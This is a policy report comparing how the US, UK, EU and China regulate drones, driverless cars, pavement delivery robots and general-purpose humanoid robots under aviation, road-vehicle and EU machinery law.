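The proposal has two kinds of authorisation. A permit would cover smaller, lower-risk operations, such as deliveries by a company with up to 100 active drones weighing no more than 55 pounds each. A certificate would allow larger or riskier operations, but the FAA would oversee them more closely and require a formal safety management system.

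Responsibility would also move from an individual pilot to the operator, usually a company. The company would appoint an operations supervisor with overall responsibility for its flights, and flight coordinators to watch the drones and intervene when necessary. None of them would need a pilot certificate. The FAA expects the drones to fly themselves and staff to give simple commands, such as to land or change route.

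Nor would the drones need type certificates. A manufacturer would test its design against industry standards that the FAA has accepted, then declare to the FAA that the design complies. If the FAA accepts the declaration, operators may use the drone. This "airworthiness acceptance" lies between self-certification and type approval. How thoroughly anyone tests a learned model would depend on the standards, and hence on whether the engineers who write them can agree on a test. (A separate measure restricts the sale of new foreign-made models.)

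The proposal also affects how well a drone must detect other aircraft. Not all small private aircraft broadcast their position. According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast would have to give way to Part 108 drones in some circumstances. The exceptions include aircraft near airports, in the busier classes of controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The pilots' association AOPA wants the FAA to keep the existing right-of-way rules and require drones to detect every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts.

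AOPA's version would rely more on the drone's perception, which is often a learned system and can miss things. The FAA's version would make the drone's task easier by requiring other airspace users to carry equipment. The FAA reopened comments on the issue in January 2026, and the Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance.

A companion rule, Part 146, would govern firms that supply data services to drone operators. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, from the drone industry association AUVSI, describes the two proposals together as among the most consequential in the history of US commercial drones.

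Neither is law yet. Congress gave the FAA until 7 December 2026 to issue the final Part 108. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the text went on 10 July to the White House office that reviews regulations and was still there on the morning of 8 December. The FAA had also missed the deadline for publishing the proposal, by nearly 11 months. Until a final rule takes effect, Part 107 and the waivers still govern these flights, and the final version may differ from the proposal.

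### The United Kingdom

The UK kept a version of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) after leaving the EU, with the same three categories. Flights beyond visual line of sight normally fall in the specific category and need an authorisation from the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA). Since 23 April 2025, the CAA has accepted its own version of the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) as a way to meet the legal duty to assess risk (Mortimer, 2025, *Publication of CAP722B Edition 5, UK SORA AMC/GM and RPC AMC/GM*).

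BVLOS flights are easier to justify in some places, such as what the CAA calls an atypical air environment. This includes the air right beside a building or a power line, where crewed aircraft rarely fly. A drone inspecting a bridge from a few metres away runs little risk of meeting a helicopter, so the operator can concentrate on the risk to people below. Flying in such places lowers the risk from a learned model's mistakes without testing the model.

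The UK CAA's *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions* distinguishes automatic from autonomous flight, as EASA does. For example, a drone that loses its radio link and flies home by a pre-programmed procedure is not autonomous. The UK definitions therefore have the same gap for a drone that picks its own route under a pilot's supervision.

### China

China's main drone law, an interim regulation from the State Council and the Central Military Commission, has applied since 1 January 2024. It sorts drones into five classes, from micro to large, mainly by weight and performance. Drones in the three lighter classes, up to 25 kg at take-off, need no airworthiness approval but must meet mandatory national standards. Medium and large drones need airworthiness approval from the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC).

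China's definitions of the lighter drone classes require that a person be able to intervene at any point in the flight. The medium class covers any drone of up to 150 kg that does not qualify as micro, light or small. On that wording, a 5 kg drone that nobody can override counts as medium and needs airworthiness approval. EU law reaches a similar result by moving the flight, rather than the aircraft, into a stricter category. Under both systems, a drone that a person can override avoids the extra scrutiny, no matter how its route is chosen.

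The regulation also lets lighter drones fly in much of the airspace below 120 metres without a flight application. Operators must still apply for certain activities there, including dropping objects, flying in swarms and relaying control through mobile-phone masts or the internet. The requirement for relayed control could affect a drone that takes its commands from a model in the cloud.

China's revised Civil Aviation Law, in force since 1 July 2026, writes into statute the duty to obtain airworthiness approval for drones, unless they are exempt. It also requires manufacturers to give each drone a unique identification code. The main product standard, GB 42590-2023, has been compulsory since June 2024. It covers 17 areas, including electronic fences that keep drones out of forbidden zones, emergency response, wind resistance, and obstacle sensing and avoidance. Two further standards, on registration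 before first use and on identification in flight, followed in May 2026.

These standards cover functions that an inspector can test one at a time, such as stopping at an electronic fence. They are less useful for assessing a model's judgement, such as its choice between landing in a playground and landing on a road.

China has gone further than the EU, US or UK in certifying pilotless passenger aircraft. In October 2023, its aviation regulator, the CAAC, granted a type certificate to EHang's two-seat EH216-S, which carries no pilot and flies planned routes while staff monitor it from the ground. The certificate shows that an authority can approve an aircraft without a pilot on board when the route is fixed, but it is not a precedent for approving a model that decides where to go.

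### Indoors, on the ground and in the gripper

EASA excludes flights indoors and in closed spaces such as silos and mines from the EU drone regulation if the drone is very unlikely to escape into the open air. UK and US aviation rules also do not apply to flights inside buildings. The exclusion makes sense because aviation rules protect airspace and the people beneath it, but it means that a drone flying among warehouse workers needs no aviation authorisation, even if the same drone would need an EASA design check to cross the street outside. Safety indoors therefore depends on workplace and product-safety law.

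SORA estimates how often a drone will fall out of the sky or hit another aircraft, and how many people would die. A drone with legs or wheels could land safely and then knock someone over on the pavement, and none of SORA's ten steps measures that risk.

EU law counts an arm or gripper attached to a drone as payload if it plays no part in flying the aircraft. In the open category, the pilot must check before take-off that any extra payload does not take the drone over its weight limit, but a drone with a gripper can pick up a heavy object after the check. The rules on dangerous goods and on dropping things limit what the drone may carry and release, but they do not cover whether it has picked up the right object or handed it to the right person. If a drone takes the wrong medicine from a shelf and delivers it to a patient, the flight may still have complied with every aviation rule.

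## How do road-vehicle rules govern a car without a driver?

Under road law, vehicle regulators check that a car's brakes and lights work, and licensing authorities separately check that the driver can drive. Because of these checks, a licensed driver can take an approved car almost anywhere, whereas a drone operator in Europe may need permission for each new kind of flight. A driverless car doesn't fit this division because the product is also the driver. The EU and China have responded by extending vehicle approval to the driving itself. Britain has legislated for a kind of licence for the company behind the software, and the US federal government has so far left driving ability to companies and the states.

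### Approval in small numbers in the EU

The EU has had a type-approval procedure for driverless vehicles since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers cars, buses, vans and lorries in three situations: carrying people or goods within a predefined area, as a robotaxi does; carrying them along a fixed route between two points, such as two warehouses; and parking themselves in a car park, which the industry calls automated valet parking.

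The manufacturer first describes the automated driving system (ADS), including its sensors, its software architecture and the conditions it is designed to operate in, known as its operational design domain (ODD). It then has to show how the system handles ordinary traffic, rare events such as low sun blinding a camera, and failed components. If the vehicle can't continue safely, it must perform a "minimal risk manoeuvre", which ends with it stationary in a stable state. The approval authority, or a testing service working for it, assesses the documents, the manufacturer's safety management and the vehicle's performance. The system passes only if it poses no "unreasonable risk", meaning no greater overall risk than a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

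A certificate alone doesn't allow the manufacturer to put its cars on the road, because member states keep control over traffic and local transport services. In Germany, for example, a company also needs regional approval for the area where the cars will operate.

The EU also limits how many driverless vehicles can be registered. They reached the market through a small-series scheme, which allows no more than 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type per year across the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepared to lift this limit, but only for valet parking. The Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) completed the change in June by adding valet parking to the systems that a mass-produced vehicle may have. Robotaxis and driverless lorries remain under the small-series limit.

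Under the valet-parking rules, the car may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with anything in its path, a stricter duty than the one for driverless vehicles in ordinary traffic. Testers place an object at up to eight spots, such as behind a curve or just past the top of a downward ramp, and check that the car stops. However, the rules define the object as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, and the manufacturer specifies its size. A system that fails to detect crawling toddlers could therefore be tested with something larger. The approval authority can prevent this if it notices the problem, because it sets the pass criteria and can ask for more tests.

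### The safety case

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulation in Geneva adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles. It adopted two texts because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types and recognise one another's certificates, including EU members, the UK and Japan. A parallel Global Technical Regulation is for the United States and China, which have to write the requirements into their own law.

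Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of that period, in late January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's members object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave an earlier expected date, about a month after the vote. The regulation won't automatically lift the EU's limit on robotaxi numbers, which comes from the EU's own legislation.

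Most vehicle rules set a test and a pass mark. The new rules depend more on how the manufacturer manages safety, how it argues that the vehicle is safe and what it reports once the vehicle is on the road. A co-chair of the drafting group explained this choice to the forum in March, according to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulation.

The manufacturer first needs an audited safety management system. Auditors check, for instance, who can stop a software release and whether reports of near misses reach the engineers. The manufacturer must also write a safety case to justify selling the vehicle, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

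Suppose a company wants to run robotaxis in a city with many school buses. Its safety case would include the claim that the car always stops for a school bus with its warning lights flashing. The company might support this with a million simulated encounters, varying the weather, the traffic and the position of the bus. It would then repeat some of them on a test track with a real bus and compare the results. If the real car needs three more metres to stop than the simulated one, the company can't rely on the simulator until it has explained the difference. Finally, it would test the car on public roads to look for situations that nobody had thought to simulate, such as a bus half hidden by a rubbish lorry.

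The UNECE rules use the safety of a competent human driver as their overall standard, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The manufacturer must keep monitoring the system after approval, and the vehicle must record safety-relevant data.

A safety case can deal with hazards that a fixed test leaves out. It also gives the manufacturer, which chooses the claims and collects most of the evidence, a lot of influence over its own examination. An authority with few specialists may struggle to find the weak step in an argument that runs to thousands of pages, and other countries will then have to accept its certificate. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation, welcomes the rules but treats them as a beginning, not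 as "definitive validation" of the technology.

Governments are already discussing a second phase. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed in October 2026 that manufacturers should have an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures.

### Standards for human drivers in the United States

Carmakers in the United States self-certify their vehicles to the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover matters such as braking distance, lights and crash protection. None of the standards covers how well a vehicle drives itself, because the regulators who wrote them assumed a licensed human would be driving. A conventional car with an added automated driving system (ADS) can therefore meet every federal standard and still drive badly.

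A car without a steering wheel or pedals may drive well and still break the rules. The brake standard, for example, requires a control that a person works by hand or foot. A company can ask the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for an exemption, which normally covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. Amazon's Zoox, whose robotaxi has no manual controls, received one in July 2026.

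Tesla did not go through the exemption process for its Cybercab, another robotaxi without manual controls. NHTSA is now investigating the Cybercabs Tesla has deployed in Austin, according to *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026). Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, takes the investigation as a sign that the agency is "super frustrated with Tesla". The investigation shows a weakness of self-certification, though it is not a finding that Tesla broke the law. The government may examine whether cars meet safety standards only after they are carrying passengers.

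NHTSA also wants to change the standards themselves. *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles* (Popa, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the agency proposed removing the requirement for a manual brake control from Standard 135, which would help both Tesla and Zoox. The change would apply only to vehicles that no human will ever drive. These vehicles would still have to stop within the same distance, but testers would command the brakes in another way, according to *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (Claims Journal, 2026). Such a test shows that a car can stop on the software's command, but not that the software will detect a child in the road.

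A separate rule would address the software. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, described the plan in an interview for Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The agency will first ask the public and the industry which "behavioral competencies" a driverless car needs, then write tests for them. It aims to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The U.S. Department of Transportation confirmed the aim in September 2026, when it included the first competency standards in its national strategy for automated vehicles (*Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*). In the meantime, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and taking comments until July 2027. The guidance may include chapters on safety cases, roadworks and remote assistance, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

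The American plan differs from the UN approach because federal law requires vehicle safety standards to use objective terms, and self-certification needs a test that gives the same result whether the manufacturer or the government runs it. Morrison wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. A safety case can't provide that certainty, because two competent assessors may disagree about it.

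But a fixed list of tests covers only the situations on the list, and developers can train a system to pass them. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has recently had trouble with several different situations. It recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended motorway trips after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, and its cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. In Texas, one entered floodwater, and ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) links that incident to a recall of about 3,500 vehicles, more than twice as many as the EU would let a company register of one type in a year. A sensible list of tests would include school buses and roadworks, but it might well have left out flooded roads before this happened, so a list would probably need a safety case or close monitoring alongside it.

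### States, cities and Congress

Federal standards apply to the vehicle, while the states decide who may drive on their roads. A robotaxi company must therefore meet the rules of each state where it operates. California's motor vehicle department issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one and a third for commercial deployment, and a separate commission authorises paid rides. Texas long allowed driverless cars with few conditions, but now requires state authorisation for commercial services.

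Washington, D.C., has yet to allow robotaxi services. A bill to permit them stalled in a council committee in November 2026 amid concerns about jobs and public safety (Collins, 2026, *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*). Other cities often have less say. California leaves most decisions about robotaxis to state agencies, so San Francisco has taken its complaints to the federal government. The complaints followed traffic jams on 4 July and malfunctions during a power cut (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*).

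Members of Congress have tried to replace this patchwork for almost a decade. The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act in 2017, but the Senate did not. A new bill with the same name would raise the limit on exemptions far above 2,500 vehicles and require developers to prepare a safety case. In *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, Carney (July 2026) blames resistance to driverless cars on lawyers who earn their living from crashes. A less self-interested objection to such bills is that a national law could stop states from setting their own conditions before any federal test of driving ability exists.

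### Permits for named roads in China

China approves vehicles before sale, as the EU does, but it has been more cautious with private cars than its busy robotaxi trade might suggest. In December 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology gave two models the first conditional permits for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but can ask the human to take over. One, from Changan, may drive itself at up to 50 km/h in congested traffic on certain roads in Chongqing. The other, from BAIC's Arcfox brand, may drive itself at up to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing. Companies chosen for the trial operate the cars, so ordinary buyers can't use the function under these permits.

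Robotaxis depend mainly on permission from cities. A company typically starts with a safety driver in a small district, and the city lets it expand the area or remove the safety driver as it builds a record. This lets officials learn from experience, but a company that has satisfied one city may have to start again in another.

A mandatory national standard would make China's technical requirements uniform. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the standard will build on the UN text and add more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4, including user training. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports that drafting was complete by late June 2026 and the standard was going through approval. It will also include standardised test scenarios, so China seems to be combining the UN's broad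 assessment with the kind of fixed tests that American officials want.

### A legal stand-in for the driver

Traffic law gives hundreds of duties to "the driver", who must obey signals, stop after a collision and make way for ambulances. When a car has no driver, someone else has to take on these duties. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides them up more completely than any law in the other three jurisdictions.

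Under the Act, a car counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a human watching it or the road. The government decides this using a statement of safety principles, which must aim for at least the safety of "careful and competent" human drivers. The government can authorise a car that meets the test, and the authorisation names an authorised self-driving entity that answers for how the car drives. This entity is usually the carmaker or the software developer, and it must have a good reputation, enough money and the ability to keep the car safe. The government can fine it or suspend the authorisation.

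The rest depends on whether the journey needs a human in the car. If it does, that person is the "user-in-charge". They can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but they must be fit to drive and take over when the system properly warns them. They also remain responsible for matters such as insurance. If the journey doesn't need a user-in-charge, a licensed "no-user-in-charge operator" must oversee it, and anyone in the car is only a passenger.

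If a British robotaxi runs a red light, the regulator would look to the authorised self-driving entity, because the fault lies in the driving. If the car stops correctly after a sensor fails but blocks an ambulance for ten minutes because nobody in the control room answers its alert, the operator would probably be at fault, even if the software worked correctly. American regulators face the same problem without this division of duties. Morrison has called on companies to stop their cars from obstructing emergency crews, pointing out that the crews don't bring extra people to move the cars.

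Most of the British system is not yet operating. The Act became law in May 2024, but it relies on detailed regulations, and the government plans to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. In June 2025, the government announced that it would bring one part forward to spring 2026: a permit scheme for small commercial pilot services without safety drivers. A taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London.

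Other jurisdictions have partial answers. The EU's type-approval rules allow for a "remote intervention operator", who can tell the car to stop or confirm a manoeuvre the car proposes while stationary. The operator is not allowed to drive the car, so the ADS remains in control. German law requires a human "technical supervisor" for driverless vehicles. Texas traffic law has treated the owner of the ADS as the operator since 2017. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, because there is no driver to ticket. Shenzhen's local rules apply traffic penalties to the vehicle's owner or manager.

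These arrangements determine who must obey traffic law and who loses permission to operate. Insurance and liability law separately determine who compensates an injured pedestrian.

### Why road law is ahead

No other regime has gone this far in regulating a machine's judgement, and driving is an unusually suitable task for the attempt. A driverless car's only job, whatever the traffic, is to reach a destination without hitting anything or breaking traffic law. Its surroundings are also fairly orderly, with lanes, signs and rules that other people mostly follow. An operator can keep the car out of snow or an unfamiliar district by excluding them from the ODD.

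Regulators can also compare driverless cars with human drivers, because police, hospitals and insurers have recorded crashes for decades. In the US, a little over one person dies on the road per 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars have crash records too, partly because regulators require companies to report crashes. No comparable figure exists for how often a careful person doing housework breaks a glass, scalds a child or gives a grandparent the wrong pill.

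The safety benchmark is still open to disagreement. The EU compares a driverless vehicle with a manually driven one in similar conditions, which on a literal reading includes vehicles with drunk or exhausted drivers. Britain compares it with a careful and competent driver, so a system could match the average on British roads and still fall short of the British standard. A lower standard would bring the cars into use sooner and might save lives if they replaced the worst drivers first, but a higher one might be easier to defend to the family of someone killed by a mistake that a sober, attentive person would not have made.

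### When the car learns to drive end to end

Developers of driverless cars traditionally split the software into modules. One finds pedestrians and vehicles, another predicts their movements, and a third plans a path. Engineers can test the pedestrian detector separately by running it on 100,000 labelled pictures and counting the people it misses. In end-to-end driving, a single network turns camera images into a path or into steering and braking commands, and it learns mainly from recordings of human driving. Tesla and the British company Wayve take this approach, which resembles the way a vision-language-action model (VLA) controls a robot.

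None of the four jurisdictions bans end-to-end driving. The UN rules are technology neutral, as Siddartha Khastgir points out in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). A track test also works the same way however the software reaches its decisions, because it checks the car's behaviour, such as whether it stops for a bus.

Explaining the result is harder. On the EU's application form, manufacturers provide a diagram of the system's functions and describe how they determine its logic. The regulation's definition of driving lists separate subtasks, such as recognising objects and planning manoeuvres. In an end-to-end system, one network may do all of these at once, and the assessor learns little from a diagram of it. A developer can make the network output the pedestrians it detects, but its planned path may not depend on that output.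 The safety case must then rely more on the car's behaviour, and the assessor needs a larger and more varied set of tests.

End-to-end driving systems are also repaired differently from modular ones. If a modular car fails to stop for school buses, an engineer may be able to find the faulty module and add an explicit rule. With an end-to-end system, the developer usually adds examples of school buses to the training data and retrains the network. The new version may handle buses better but roundabouts worse, so testing it only with buses would not be enough. EU rules attach an identification number to the approved software, which helps an authority tell which version it assessed but doesn't show how much retraining has changed the network.

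End-to-end software often reaches the public first as Level 2 assistance, with a human still legally driving. On paper, the human's supervision makes up for many of the gaps in the evidence about the software. In Europe, Tesla obtained a national approval for its supervised system and sought recognition across the EU. The European Transport Safety Council objects in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that a committee meeting in private could allow hands-off driving in cities across Europe based on one country's decision. In June 2026, Sweden's transport authority urged the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits (Vimal, 2026, *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software*). If the car speeds under supervision, the person behind the wheel still commits the offence.

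Even an end-to-end car has a much narrower task than a general-purpose robot. The EU's definition of driving excludes "strategic" decisions, such as choosing the destination. The passenger makes those decisions, and the authority assesses only how the car gets there. A household robot told to tidy the kitchen has to decide what to move, where to put it and what to leave alone. A regulator that excluded those decisions from its assessment would miss many of the errors that make such a robot dangerous.

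### Pavement robots and other machines outside the rules

A delivery robot on the pavement shares much of its technology with a driverless car, but vehicle law mostly does not cover it. Under EU law, a motor vehicle must have at least four wheels and a design speed above 25 km/h. The separate EU law on motorcycles and light four-wheelers excludes vehicles without a seat. A six-wheeled robot that carries groceries at walking pace therefore needs no type approval under either law. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Regulation 185 will cover some light four-wheeled vehicles as well as cars and lorries, so it may help makers of small delivery pods that use the road, but it will not apply to robots that stay on the pavement.

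National and local traffic rules fill part of the gap. Estonia changed its traffic law in 2017 to allow delivery robots. In Britain, the Highway Act 1835 forbids people to drive carriages on footpaths, and it is unclear how this applies to a robot. Companies have still run delivery services in towns such as Milton Keynes with the agreement of local councils. Some Chinese cities issue permits for small delivery vehicles and treat them much like bicycles.

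In the United States, a motor vehicle is one built mainly for public roads, so a pavement robot appears to fall outside NHTSA's standards. Many states have instead passed laws on "personal delivery devices". Virginia's original 2017 law limited them to 50 pounds (23 kg) and 10 miles per hour. In 2020, Pennsylvania allowed devices of up to 550 pounds (250 kg) before cargo and gave them the status of pedestrians.

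Light rules make sense for a small, slow machine that can do little damage, but less so for one that weighs three times as much as an adult. The American laws on pavement robots mostly regulate size, speed and insurance, and do not require anyone to show that the robot can recognise a white cane or a toddler sitting on the kerb. A company that uses the same perception software in a robotaxi and a pavement robot may make a safety case only for the robotaxi.

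The rules for driverless cars also stop applying at the kerb. An authority can approve a van to drive itself to a customer's house, but that approval does not cover a robot that climbs out, opens the garden gate and carries a parcel up the steps.

A humanoid robot could not lawfully drive an ordinary car by sitting in it and working the pedals in either Britain or the EU, however well it drove. Britain's Act is written for vehicles whose own equipment does the driving, and EU approval likewise treats the ADS as part of a particular type of vehicle. The robot would be neither a licensed driver nor an approved part of the car.

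## Which EU rules apply to a general-purpose robot?

The EU regulates the safety of a humanoid robot in a kitchen or warehouse mainly through product law, because the robot is neither an aircraft nor a road vehicle. That law is changing. A new machinery regulation applies from January 2027, and in July 2026 the EU changed how its AI Act affects machines.

Suppose a company makes two versions of a humanoid robot that run the same vision-language-action model (VLA). Before sale, it freezes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so the model stops learning. It sells one version to families for housework and the other to warehouse operators for carrying boxes. The household robot may come under lighter rules, even though it will work around children and the warehouse robot will work around trained staff.

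### What counts as machinery

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, the Machinery Directive of 2006 governs new machines. The regulation defines machinery as linked parts, at least one of which moves under power, "joined together for a specific application". Its preamble describes a specific application as the "well-defined operations for which the product is designed".

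This wording suits a welding arm better than a robot that takes on whatever its owner asks, but the sensible reading is that "moving goods in a warehouse" is a specific application, although a broad one. A manufacturer might argue that its humanoid has no specific application and so is not machinery, but it would be strange for the law to exclude the most versatile robots because of their versatility. A manufacturer might also argue that its humanoid is only "partly completed machinery", the category for products that cannot do a job until someone builds them into something else. That argument is not strong either, because a humanoid works by itself out of the box.

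A robot body sold without its model is also covered by the Machinery Regulation, because a machine that lacks only the software for the application its manufacturer foresaw still counts as machinery. But software sold separately is covered only if it is a safety component. If a VLA performs no safety function, a company that licenses it to robot makers has no duties under the regulation, and the robot maker is responsible for what the model does.

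The regulation also covers some machines that transport law leaves out. Pavement delivery robots need no vehicle type approval, so they count as machinery, except for the risks of travelling on public roads. The regulation excludes aircraft but not machinery mounted on them. Machinery law may therefore cover the risk of a drone's gripper crushing a finger, to the extent that aviation law does not.

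Two exceptions matter for humanoids because many of them still go to laboratories and trade fairs. The regulation excludes machines specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories, but this probably doesn't cover a mass-produced humanoid that a university buys. Exhibitors may also show a non-compliant machine at a trade fair if a sign clearly says that it doesn't comply, but they must take adequate measures to protect people during demonstrations.

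### Is a household robot a household appliance?

The Machinery Regulation does not apply to "household appliances intended for domestic use" that fall under EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment, so whether the regulation covers a household humanoid depends on whether the robot is a household appliance. The regulation does not define that term.

The European Commission's guide to the old directive describes household appliances as machines for housekeeping functions such as washing, cleaning and cooking, but treats garden machines and do-it-yourself power tools as machinery. A humanoid that folds laundry and loads the dishwasher fits the description of an appliance, but one that also trims the hedge and drills holes fits it less well. A robot that is also sold to hotels is no longer intended only for domestic use, so the exclusion is hard to claim.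 The manufacturer chooses which purpose to declare, and a broader one can bring the robot under stricter rules.

Official guidance has not yet settled whether humanoids count as appliances. The text does not exclude large or mobile appliances, but there are good reasons not to treat humanoids as appliances. Legislators had washing machines in mind, and a heavy machine that walks, lifts and reaches has more in common with an industrial robot. The Commission is publishing a new guide in parts, and the four chapters available in November 2026 cover control systems and cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

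If the household robot counts as an appliance, it must meet the Radio Equipment Directive's general safety requirements, and the manufacturer can assess its safety without a notified body. The Machinery Regulation's specific rules on learning machines would not apply.

### What the warehouse robot has to do

The warehouse robot is machinery, so its maker must carry out a risk assessment. The maker first sets the limits of the machine, including its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse. Then it identifies the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe an injury would be, and designs the hazards out. Where it can't, it adds protective measures such as guards and warns users about any remaining risk. The assessment must also cover software updates the maker already foresees and any way it intends the machine's behaviour to evolve.

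The regulation then sets "essential health and safety requirements", and several of them are awkward for a machine on two legs:

- The robot must be stable enough not to fall over, or come with a means of anchoring it. A humanoid stays up only while its motors run.
- After a normal stop, the power to the motors must go off. The regulation allows a stop with the power on where the operation requires it, if the robot monitors and maintains the stop.
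- An emergency stop must end the danger as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", so a humanoid may have to kneel before its motors switch off.
- Nothing the robot is holding may fall. That is a demanding rule for a machine whose job is to carry boxes.

A machine may fall short of a requirement's objective if the state of the art makes that objective unattainable, but it must come as close as possible.

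Errors in the logic of the control system must not lead to hazardous situations either. Read strictly, this rule is hard for robot policies to meet, because they often fail in tests. A maker can still comply if a wrong movement does no harm, for instance because a conventional controller limits force and speed. Such limits work when a robot reaches for the wrong cardboard box, but they protect people less well if the box contains acid.

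The robot must also withstand reasonably foreseeable attempts by outsiders to make it dangerous, including by hacking. Because the warehouse humanoid moves about by itself, it counts as autonomous mobile machinery, which must have a "supervisory function" where relevant. This function lets a person receive alerts remotely and stop the robot, start it or move it to a safe position, but nothing else. The robot must not be able to operate while the function is off.

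### A defined task and movement space

One requirement seems to rule out general-purpose robots. It covers control systems that can act with some autonomy and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". Such a system must not cause the machine to act "beyond its defined task and movement space".

According to the preamble, EU legislators had in mind machines that perform defined tasks in structured environments but can learn new actions there. A sorting robot that discovers a better way to grip a parcel is an example. Legislators also expected machines to move into unstructured places such as building sites, but still assumed that somebody would define the task beforehand.

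A workable definition for the warehouse robot might be "carry boxes of up to 15 kilograms between aisles 1 to 6 and the conveyor". The operator can mark out the area, and the controller can keep the robot inside it. If a worker asks the robot to fetch a ladder, it has to decline, even if the model could do the job.

If the household robot counted as machinery, the rule would be harder to meet. Its movement space could be defined as the flat, excluding the balcony and the stairs. Its task is harder to define, because people buy the robot to do things that nobody listed in advance. An update like NEO's, which lets the robot attempt new tasks on request, would clearly take it outside a narrow definition. If the maker instead defined the task as "household chores", the rule would exclude very little.

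A maker that defines its robot's use broadly must assess the risks just as broadly. If it declares "household chores", it must consider boiling water, knives, medicines and crawling babies, and show what it has done about each. The rule therefore has some effect, but how much depends on how seriously the maker takes the assessment, and for most machines no outsider reads it before sale.

### When an outside body has to check

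The Machinery Regulation sorts machines into three groups, which determine whether the maker may assess conformity alone. Makers of machines listed in Part A of Annex I must involve a notified body. Makers of machines listed in Part B, such as many circular saws, may do the assessment alone if they follow harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. Makers of machines on neither list do the assessment alone.

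Humanoids are on neither list, but they can still need a notified body because Part A includes machines with embedded systems that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". The system must both evolve and perform a safety function, meaning that the maker relies on it as a protective measure.

In the warehouse robot, a neural network that detects people and slows the arms performs a safety function, but the VLA that determines how to pick up a box normally does not. If the maker follows Google DeepMind's advice to leave collision avoidance to conventional controllers, the notified body does not examine the VLA. The notified body may have to examine it if the maker relies on the VLA to keep the robot from lifting a box over someone's head, because the VLA is then a protective measure.

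Even then, *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, 2026) advises notified bodies to assess only the embedded system, not the complete machine. For the warehouse robot, the notified body would test the person detector and might never observe the robot carrying a box.

The Commission can add humanoids to Part A if it finds a serious inherent risk and a further ground, such as missing standards or uncertainty about how to assess a new technology. Both grounds seem to apply to humanoids. But the Commission must also consider accident data from at least the previous four years, and few humanoids have been at work for that long. Its current accident study is also limited. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery*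 (2026), the study concentrates on accidents at work because the EU's wider injury database, which includes accidents elsewhere, had a structure that was incompatible with the rest of the data.

### Does a frozen model evolve?

The word "self-evolving" therefore determines whether the rule on defined tasks applies and whether a notified body has to examine a safety function. The testing company Intertek (2025) points out that the regulation gives no explicit technical definition of the term, and warns that it may cover much more than technologists assume.

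A model with frozen weights does not evolve in the ordinary sense of the word. It produces the same kind of output for the same kind of input, however long it has been in use. If the company later trains a better version and sends it to the robot, the company has made the change, not the robot. The law's list of safety components supports this reading, because it has one entry for "software ensuring safety functions" and another for self-evolving components that use machine learning. If every trained network were self-evolving, the word "self-evolving" would add nothing to "machine learning".

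The preamble gives some support to the view that a frozen VLA still needs an outside check. It exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen VLA meets the first half of that test but arguably not the second, since nobody programmed its movements and it will attempt almost any instruction. The EU also says it requires an outside check because such systems depend on data, are opaque, act autonomously and connect to networks. Freezing the weights changes none of these, so an inspector would find a frozen network no easier to read than one that is still learning.

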